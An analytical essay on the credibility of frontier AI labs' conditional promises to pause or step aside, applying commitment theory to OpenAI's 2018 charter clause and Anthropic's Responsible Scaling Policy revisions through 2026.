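# Credibility and enforcement of AI labs' promises to pause, stop or step aside

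## What makes a promise to stop credible?

Some frontier AI labs, companies that develop AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities, have promised to pause, stop or step aside for a rival if a stated condition is met. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to building advanced AI first, and Anthropic pledged in 2023 to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Such a promise is a conditional commitment, and the condition that triggers it is its exit condition. Governments, employees, investors and rivals may rely on these promises years before anyone can see whether the lab will keep them, so their worth depends on what will make the lab act once stopping has become expensive.

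### The parts of a promise

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government announced that in the most extreme circumstances the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the commitments in full.

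The trigger is the event or finding that activates the promise. In the Seoul text, it is a risk that safeguards cannot keep below a threshold. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and other trusted actors "as appropriate". The decider is the person or body with authority to declare that the trigger has occurred. Under the Seoul text, each developer judges its own model, because companies may go ahead only if "they assess" that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. The required action is clear and severe, since the company must not develop or deploy the model. The text sets no consequence for failing to act, and it allows companies to change their approach as the science changes if they publish their reasons.

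A company could sign this promise in good faith and never be obliged to act, because it controls what is measured, how the results are judged and how the promise is worded.

The signatories also promised to publish the details in safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A framework might specify how a lab will test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and what protections the lab must have in place if it can. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most used phrases like "may consider" for a pause, and company executives usually had final authority. Every company scored below 25% on defining tolerable risk in terms an outsider could check. The scores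 rate the documents, not the labs' conduct, and several labs have since revised their frameworks. Still, the frameworks were the place to specify what would trigger a pause and who would decide, and they mostly left both to management. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes, more harshly, that there is no forum to which labs must justify their safety decisions.

### Sincere promises and credible ones

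A promise is credible if other people have reason to expect that the speaker will keep it when that means giving something up. A founder can sincerely intend to keep a promise without giving outsiders any such reason. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats an actor as committed only if going back on the action would be impossible or would leave that actor much worse off, so by that standard an announcement alone is not a commitment.

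In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can create such costs for themselves. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to convince the seller that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer's word alone proves nothing, but the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party and agree to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. The bet makes the limit real, because even a price of $16,001 would then cost the buyer $21,001 in total, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who can see the bet has to believe the limit.

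Schelling also pointed out that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. A contract of this sort shifts the negotiation to the third party, so it works only if that person is hard to reach or has their own reasons to refuse. Similarly, an enforcer named by a lab adds little credibility if they can be persuaded to release the lab from its promise.

Schelling argues that a corporation's legal right to be sued is the power to make a promise. Lenders and customers deal with a company because they can take it to court. Most of the AI labs' promises to pause, stop or step aside give nobody an equivalent power to enforce them.

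The form of the promise creates a further difficulty. A commitment device may be "soft", as when a penalty changes what an actor gains from each choice, or "hard", as when the actor removes a choice altogether. A lab's exit condition is a unilateral promise that depends on future events. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes such commitments as typically much harder to construct. This is probably because the actor has to bind itself to a whole pattern of behaviour instead of taking one irreversible step. If a lab means to keep developing AI until the trigger occurs, it cannot give up its ability to do so beforehand.

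### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when the planner announces it but no longer best when the planner must carry it out. The standard account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). For example, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it declares that it will build no dams there. People would stay away if they believed this, but they can work out that once the houses are built, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams.

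In the two-period version of the argument the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. When the second period arrives, x₁ is history, and the government picks whatever π₂ is best given that history. A planner able to bind the future would also take account of one more term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The policy people expect later can affect what they do earlier. When it does, and that earlier behaviour matters to society, choosing the best policy period by period gives a worse result than a rule fixed in advance.

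For a lab, x₁ is everything that others do because they expect it to stop when it said it would. For example, a legislature holds off on regulating, or a worried researcher takes a job there. The lab already has these benefits when the trigger occurs and it decides whether to stop. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers don't have to be "stupid or evil", or even short-sighted, for this problem to arise. An honest and intelligent planner who can choose afresh each time will also abandon the earlier plan. So evidence of the good character of a lab's leaders, which people often bring into this debate, is a weaker reason than it seems to expect the lab to stop.

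An older example of the problem is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering toward them. His problem differs slightly from the government's in the flood-plain example, because the song changes what he wants, while the government's aims stay the same. A lab may face both problems. The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the emblem of self-binding in 1979 but later grew doubtful about applying the idea to politics. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, recalls a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that political actors set out to tie other people's hands and never their own. Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view, and points out that Ulysses also restrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears. It is therefore worth checking whom an exit promise actually binds.

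### When a lab keeps its promise

A simple rule brings these considerations together. Suppose that the trigger has occurred and the lab must choose between stopping and carrying on. It keeps its promise if

H + R + qF > C

where C is what the lab gains by continuing, H is the harm from continuing that it counts as its own loss, R is the loss of reputation, q is the chance of a penalty and F is the size of that penalty. Take some invented numbers, in any unit: H = 2, R = 3 and F = 10.

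| Situation | C | H + R | qF | Total against C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's forecast when it makes the promise, with no penalty | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 against 4 | Keeps it |
| Trigger occurs, q = 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 7 against 10 | Breaks it |
| Trigger occurs, q = 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 11 against 10 | Keeps it |

The lab in the forecast is sincere, and it expects to give up only 4 by stopping, so its conscience and reputation are enough to make it keep its promise. Then its models turn out to be worth more than it guessed, and C, the value it gives up by stopping, rises to 10. A penalty of 10 will now make it stop only if the penalty is more likely than not to be imposed. If C rose to 20, the same penalty would fail even if it were certain.

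The rule treats a lab as a single calculating decision-maker, which no company is, so it is useful mainly for seeing how each quantity changes under pressure.

H is smaller than the total harm because most of the damage from a catastrophic model would fall on people outside the company. It is smaller still if the lab counts only the harm it adds to what competitors would do anyway. In a version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic reserved the option to lower its required safeguards in that situation, on the ground that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Google DeepMind's framework allowed a similar comparison.

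Concern for reputation can make a promise partly credible, so *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes too far in claiming that even a company that wants to develop AI safely cannot credibly promise to maintain its standards without external enforcement. Barro and Gordon, in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, show that a central bank's concern for its reputation can partly replace a formal rule against inflation. In their example, the outcome falls between those of the ideal rule and pure discretion, and moves closer to discretion the more heavily the policymaker discounts the future. An AI lab that believes the next two years will settle the whole industry therefore has little reason to protect its reputation for later years. Reputation also depends on publicity. In Schelling's analysis, outsiders must be able to see both the original position and the final outcome,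 and a dangerous test result that stays inside the company does not damage its reputation.

The existing figures for qF are small. Stelling and colleagues report that under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. If C runs to billions, a fine of that size would not change the developer's decision, even if it were certain to be imposed.

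A lab could also reduce what it would lose by keeping its promise. Schelling recommends breaking a large commitment into a series of small ones, so that keeping each one takes little sacrifice and others can see the early ones kept before relying on the rest. A promise to delay by a month for each missing safeguard would be easier to believe than a promise to halt everything at some critical point.

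### Denial, revision and breach

A lab that does not want to stop can avoid doing so in three ways. It can deny that the trigger occurred, claiming that the test was flawed or that the model came close to the threshold without crossing it. It can revise the promise before the promise requires it to stop. Or it can breach the promise, continuing even though it accepts that the trigger occurred and the promise stands.

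A penalty for breaking the promise applies only to open breach. The lab in the last row of the table stops because it would lose 11 by openly breaching. If it instead denies that the trigger has been met, there is no violation to punish, so qF is zero. Outsiders also cannot be sure what happened, so R might fall from 3 to 1. The lab would then lose 3 by denying the trigger and gain 10. Raising F from 10 to 100 does not change these figures, but it gives the lab more reason to choose denial or revision over breach.

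Schelling wrote, in discussing casuistry, that someone who has to retreat from a commitment looks for an excuse, "preferably a rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment". A limit that isn't defined objectively is easy to reinterpret, and when the time comes to decide, everyone who would suffer from enforcement has an interest in finding that the case falls outside it.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces 710 commitments through successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document, though developers also added 173 new commitments. Where a developer published some account of its revision, a reader of that account could not identify 64% of the material changes on a strict reading, or 30% on a lenient one. Weakenings went unidentified more often (70%) than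 strengthenings (52%). The exact percentages deserve some caution because language models did the repeat coding used to check them, and no second human coded the changes independently. Zhu declines to infer that developers intended to conceal the changes.

One of the traced changes shows how revising a threshold can make it easier for a lab to deny having crossed it. Google DeepMind had set a threshold at AI that speeds up research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. The next version referred only to "historical rates" and gave no figure, which makes it much harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

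A lab can evade a promise to stop by denying that the conditions for stopping have been met. Preventing this requires a measurable trigger and someone other than the lab to decide whether it has been reached. The lab could also rewrite the promise, unless something hinders it, such as a waiting period or a requirement for another body's consent. Current law provides few such obstacles. In California, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days.

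### The case for flexibility

Labs can reasonably reply that they made their promises before the models existed or anyone had designed the tests. A rigid promise may later require a lab to do something harmful. If a careful lab stops as promised because a crude test gave a false alarm, and a careless competitor takes over its customers and best researchers, keeping the promise will have made the world less safe. Stelling and colleagues criticize discretionary wording but grant that it may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty, and that some weakened commitments may reflect learning.

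Kydland and Prescott answer that a rule can, in principle, specify different actions for different observable circumstances. But someone has to foresee those circumstances, which is the hard part in AI. Kydland and Prescott also suggest letting changes to a rule take effect only after a delay, perhaps two years, except in emergencies. Two years looks far too long for AI. Anthropic's framework first appeared in September 2023, and Zhu's collection contains nine versions of it. A lab under competitive pressure will also be inclined to decide that the emergency exception applies.

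In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political economist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him up or the one who later orders his release. In the story the answer is clearly the first, because the Sirens' song has taught Ulysses nothing about the rocks. A lab that wants to revise its promise may have learned a great deal since making it, but it also has more money at stake. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it changed its mind for good reasons or bad ones. The need for flexibility is therefore a good argument for letting somebody revise an exit condition, but a poor one for giving that power to the managers who would have to stop.

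### Who could hold the ropes

Inside a company, the obvious candidate to enforce an exit promise is the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can overrule or dismiss them. But in an ordinary company the shareholders elect the board, so the directors answer to the people who would lose money if the promise were kept. Few boards have a body set up for the job. Nine of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less on having a board-level risk committee.

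Some labs have become public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This structure allows a board to sacrifice profit for safety but does not specify when it should. Directors who weighed the two and chose not to stop could say that they had met their duty.

A nonprofit parent is an organisation without shareholders that controls a for-profit company, as OpenAI's does, usually through the power to appoint and remove its directors. Because nobody can demand a return from the parent, it should be harder to dissuade from enforcing the company's promise to stop. But the parent may hold much of its wealth as stock in the company, in which case a pause would cost it money too.

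## What became of OpenAI's promise to stop competing?

In its 2018 charter, a one-page statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

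OpenAI's promise goes further than a pause because it offered to use its researchers and computers to help a competitor. The offer fits OpenAI's statement near the top of its charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach a good outcome. It fits less well with a later statement that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective.

### What the words require

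OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious" in the charter or name anyone to apply the terms. By default, OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies, and its managers and investors would lose the most if it decided that one did.

It is also unclear who should make the forecast. A rival knows most about its own progress but may want to hide or exaggerate it. The meaning of "success" is unclear too. Suppose three labs are evenly matched and there is a 60% chance of at least one of them building AGI within two years. Each then has a 20% chance of getting there first. But if the labs are so close that the other two would follow the winner within weeks, each has nearly a 60% chance of building AGI in that time. No lab then meets the condition if "success" means being first, but all three do, including OpenAI, if it means building AGI at all.

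The words "before we do" make the clause even harder to apply, because in a tight race OpenAI can always reply that it is just as close to AGI as its rival. The clause applies most clearly when one project is far ahead and least clearly in a tight race, which is the situation OpenAI said it was worried about.

"Assisting" could mean a merger, a loan of researchers and computing power, or just sharing safety research. "Stop competing with" could mean leaving AGI development altogether or only not racing one particular lab. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the clause as about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them", which sounds milder than the original. The specifics also depend on an agreement, so the rival would have to accept the help.

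Almost nobody would be in a position to object if OpenAI failed to keep its promise to stop competing. In 2019, when it created a company that could take investors' money, OpenAI announced that all investors and employees sign agreements putting the charter first, even at the expense of their financial stake. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) quotes this as evidence of how seriously OpenAI once took its mission. The agreements were a real concession, since an investor who had signed would have had little ground to object if OpenAI stepped aside. But they do not seem to have given anyone a way to object if OpenAI kept competing. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce the charitable purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but a board can argue that continuing to compete serves that purpose.

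### A promise with a veto attached

OpenAI took credit for the clause while still far from having to act on it. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause first among the features of OpenAI's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome, ahead of the cap on shareholders' returns and the nonprofit's control.

By then Microsoft may already have had the power to block a merger, the most complete way of keeping the promise. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment in an April 2026 New Yorker report, quoted in *OpenAI #16* by the blogger thezvi. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, gave chief executive Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the promise at the top. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any merger by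 OpenAI. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. In this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this.

The details of the confrontation deserve some caution because Amodei now runs a competitor and the story draws on his own notes and memory, but they matter less than the veto itself. Tech Brew, summarizing the same investigation, also describes it as a veto over any merger under the clause. OpenAI could still have lent a rival staff or computing power, but an investor with a great deal to lose could have blocked anything that amounted to a merger. *Planning for AGI and beyond* does not mention the veto.

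The promise became more doubtful when OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. In April 2025 Hedley and colleagues, a group that included former OpenAI employees and opposed the plan, wrote that OpenAI had not said publicly whether the new company would honour the promise, and that even if it committed to do so, it could easily back out later. A month later OpenAI (2025) defended its revised plans in a letter to California's attorney general. The letter cited the charter for its definition of AGI, so the company evidently still regarded the charter as current, at least as a source of definitions.

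### The argument that the trigger had occurred

In March 2026 a blog post argued that OpenAI had met its own condition for stopping and should stop competing. According to the summary in daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, the post noted that Altman's predictions had shortened until they pointed to AGI in roughly two years, and that public leaderboards placed OpenAI's best models behind those of Anthropic and Google.

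Altman's own statements gave critics plenty of material. Hedley and colleagues quote him as "confident we know how to build AGI" in January 2025, and as expecting it "during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. In June 2025 he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Farrow and Marantz suggest that this was arguably the moment when OpenAI might, under its charter, stop competing and start cooperating.

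The argument depends on three premises: AGI is probably about two years away, a rival will probably build it before OpenAI does, and that rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. Altman's forecasts support only the first. They may even count against the second, because when OpenAI's chief executive says "we know how to build AGI", he is presumably talking about his own company.

Leaderboards are poor evidence of how close a lab is to AGI. They compare released models on particular tests or by users' preferences, while OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A lab can lead a ranking without being close to AGI, or trail in one while keeping a stronger model to itself. Anthropic provided better evidence in April, when it began working with cybersecurity companies to fix thousands of previously unknown flaws that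 its new model, Claude Mythos, had found, but this showed a lead in only one kind of work. OpenAI would be right to reject the rankings as a measure of closeness to AGI, but its charter doesn't contain a better one.

OpenAI could also point out that the two-year figure was only an example. It wrote that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance, so meeting that condition would not automatically oblige it to act. That reading is correct, but if the typical condition had been met, one would expect OpenAI at least to explain why this case was not typical. The wording would also have allowed it to step aside earlier, at lower odds.

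The third condition gives OpenAI the most discretion, because OpenAI never agreed to accept anyone else's opinion of a rival's values. Google is an unlikely beneficiary, since Hedley and colleagues recount that OpenAI's founders started the organisation partly because they did not want Google to build AGI first. Anthropic is a more natural candidate, since former OpenAI employees founded it, including the man who had fought to keep the clause. Hedley and colleagues urged the attorneys general to ask whether OpenAI's position was that other frontier companies are not mission-aligned, and to ask for its reasons. That was a good question, because a public "no" would have committed OpenAI to treating some rival as eligible, and OpenAI would have had to defend a "yes".

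The March argument shows that Altman's own forecasts had brought the two-year part of the condition close to being met. It does not establish that the trigger had occurred, and the other parts of the condition depended on judgements that nobody had a duty to make.

### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to step aside is not among them, and the closest statement to it is a sentence under resilience about working with others.

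| | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to avoid | A late race with too little time for safety | A few companies controlling superintelligence |
| Occasion for cooperating | A suitable project is close to building AGI first | Serious alignment, safety or societal problems remain unsolved |
| What OpenAI would do | Stop competing with the project and assist it | Collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before proceeding further |
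| Form of words | "we commit" | "We expect" |

The new sentence is broader in one respect, because it allows for OpenAI to hold back over unsolved problems whoever is in the lead, even if no rival has the right values. But it is only a prediction that periods of holding back will come. It contains no commitment to stop competing and not even an illustrative threshold.

OpenAI's view of competition has changed as well. In 2018 it treated a race as the danger and was willing to leave it. In 2026 Altman's main concern is that power over AI will end up in too few hands. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" on his personal blog that month, and argued for sharing the technology so that nobody has the ring. By November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were writing in OpenAI's *People must remain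 in control of the future* that competition between companies "drives progress", gives people more options and helps prevent power from becoming concentrated.

OpenAI could reasonably have decided, eight years on, that the step-aside promise was a mistake. If two leading labs combined their researchers and computers, they would create the sort of concentration that Altman now warns against. The charter contained this tension from the start, because it also commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". But Altman did not argue in *Our principles* that the promise was a mistake. He mentions neither the clause nor the charter there, even though he promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

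Press coverage mostly dealt with the general shift. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a move away from long-term risk and toward AI as a tool already changing society. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* interpreted the adaptability principle as reserving OpenAI's right to change course. Desmarais went further and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That is probably right about what the company will do, but it overstates what OpenAI had announced, because the company had not withdrawn the charter.

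### Two texts and no ruling

The charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, two months after the new principles appeared, and still opened with the statement that it "describes the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". Three weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) had listed Altman's five principles in a public policy agenda as the "five core principles" that guide its work, without mentioning the charter. OpenAI appears never to have said which of the two documents governs. Tech Brew reports that, according to insiders, the charter no longer guides the company's behaviour.

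Of the three ways a promise can fail, this is closest to revision. OpenAI published a new set of principles without the promise, then described its work by reference to the new set. The revision is incomplete because anyone, including OpenAI, can still quote the old wording. Denial would require OpenAI to claim that no rival met the condition, and it does not seem to have done so. Breach would require a trigger that had clearly occurred, and the March argument was not enough to establish that one had.

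OpenAI had replaced important statements of its purpose before it dropped the step-aside promise. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the mission descriptions in the OpenAI nonprofit's annual tax filings from 2016 to 2024. Until 2021 the nonprofit's stated goal was to "help the world build safe AI technology". That year the goal became to develop and deploy safe AI itself, a small edit that points the same way as the loss of the promise. In 2024 the nonprofit cut the statement to a single sentence, removing the word "safely" and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The edits are weak evidence of intent, because these are short entries on a form and the 2024 sentence closely matches the mission in the charter.

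The charter did not say who would decide whether a project met its condition, or when, so OpenAI could let the promise lapse without having to deny that the condition had been met. If the charter had required the nonprofit's board to publish a finding every year, the directors would have had to state in 2026 that Anthropic was not close to AGI, not ahead of OpenAI, or not value-aligned. Outsiders could then have compared their reasons with Altman's forecasts. To escape this duty, OpenAI would have had to repeal it openly.

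If Farrow and Marantz are right about the 2019 deal, OpenAI's board would have needed Microsoft's permission to merge with the leading project, even if the promise had said that the board would decide when its condition was met.

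## Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause?

Anthropic's promise to pause was much more detailed than OpenAI's promise to step aside. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework it first published in September 2023, Anthropic specified which dangerous capabilities would count, what safeguards they would require and who would decide. In February 2026 it publicly withdrew the promise and gave its reasons. It argued mainly that a company pausing alone might let less careful developers take the lead, and that its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to convince anyone else that a danger had arrived.

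### How the pause rule worked

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that could seriously help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon needed ASL-3 safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic promised to pause if it was about to reach the next level of capability and the matching safeguards weren't ready. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it still pledged not to train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels".

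Under the second version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying it out, made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold. The officer was co-founder Sam McCandlish and then, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, co-founder Jared Kaplan. The chief executive and the officer also proposed amendments, which the board of directors approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect most of the board. Managers therefore could not change the promise on their own, but nobody outside the company could decide that it was time to pause.

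The promise had an exception from the start, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could also do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have had to press the US government for regulation. Anthropic put the exception in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was binding.

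Anthropic also changed the thresholds and safeguards several times before 2026, and three of these changes made the rule easier to satisfy. In October 2024 it decided that early signs of a model being able to copy itself and survive on its own would lead to more testing instead of automatically leading to stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a technical reason each time, and it also added new thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research.

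### What replaced it

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Capability | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends to every frontier developer |
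|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helps expert teams make new and far deadlier ones | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security against state-level theft |
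| Could sabotage important systems, including the training of later models | Describe capabilities, monitoring and risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that the systems will not do so |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the models' alignment and report on the results | Make a strong argument that neither states, insiders nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

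The plans in the middle column are substantive, but they do not include stopping. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry them out.

Anthropic now sets its targets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of "ambitious but achievable" goals that it says are "not hard commitments". It may change them, though it promises to try not to lower a goal just because it cannot meet it. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished this in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target. In October it also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan.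 15, 2027* (2026). A company can meet goals like these while training ever more capable models, so they press its safety teams to deliver but do not restrain its other work.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what its models can do, how it guards against the dangers, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether to go ahead. If the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway plays a "major role" in their case, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. This check is useful because the argument is convenient for Anthropic, but the company does not specify who judges whether the argument's role is major. Anthropic requires outside experts to review the report only in limited circumstances.

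Under the governance section, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on those reports. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were safe. The board still approves amendments after consulting the Trust. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, without a waiting period for objections.

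### The duty to delay that remains

Anthropic kept a duty to delay development and deployment in two situations, set out in an appendix on competitors. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it defined in February as models that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
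| It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make a strong safety argument | Delay its own highly capable models until it matches those competitors' overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a "significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No duty to delay |
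| Anthropic cannot tell how close or how careful its competitors are | Use its "best judgment" |

The last two rows describe when a promise to stop would matter most. In a close race, one careless competitor frees Anthropic from the duty to delay. Anthropic also needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies before it must delay, so it may carry on if the evidence is uncertain. Such evidence will often be missing, because labs keep their strongest models and many of their security measures secret.

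The narrower promise is easier to believe than the old one. A lab that is well ahead loses relatively little by waiting, and it may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic could lose more under the second duty, since it might have to hold back a model while careful competitors sell theirs. But it would know those competitors had accepted similar burdens.

### The later versions

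Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest version, keeps the February wording of the two duties to delay. But Anthropic changed the surrounding text and the definition of "highly capable", on which both duties depend.

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.1, of 2 April, as clarifying that it could pause in other circumstances too. Under the current text, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix does not require it. This adds no obligation, because Anthropic was always free to consider pausing. The next two versions did not change when Anthropic must delay. Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the Trust more power over external review. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for new biological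 and chemical weapons and the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.

The April and July amendments replaced the test for highly capable models. A model now meets the test if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the test if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly due in part to automated research, and further acceleration looks likely. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years of that progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

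In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, however much of it was due to AI. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI, and AI restored it, AI would have doubled the pace of research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress does not qualify. That aim is sensible, but the amendment also removes a case that could have triggered the duty to delay.

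Four months later Anthropic concluded that it had met the revised threshold. It disclosed this on 10 November in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based the finding on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

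The finding did not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything. The first duty would apply only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, and the second only if it had strong evidence that every competitor at that level was careful. It is also unclear whether the "highly capable" part of the condition has been met, because the duty applies to a model that exists or is imminent. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or when it expected them. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

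### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused alone to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It admitted in February that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

This is a serious argument, since most of the danger from AI does not depend on any single lab. But under an exception that Anthropic had broadened in 2024, the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic could therefore have prepared for a careless competitor without giving up the promise in every other case.

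Anthropic (2026) also described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds when it announced the new version. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but evidence like this persuaded few of them. It added that US politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

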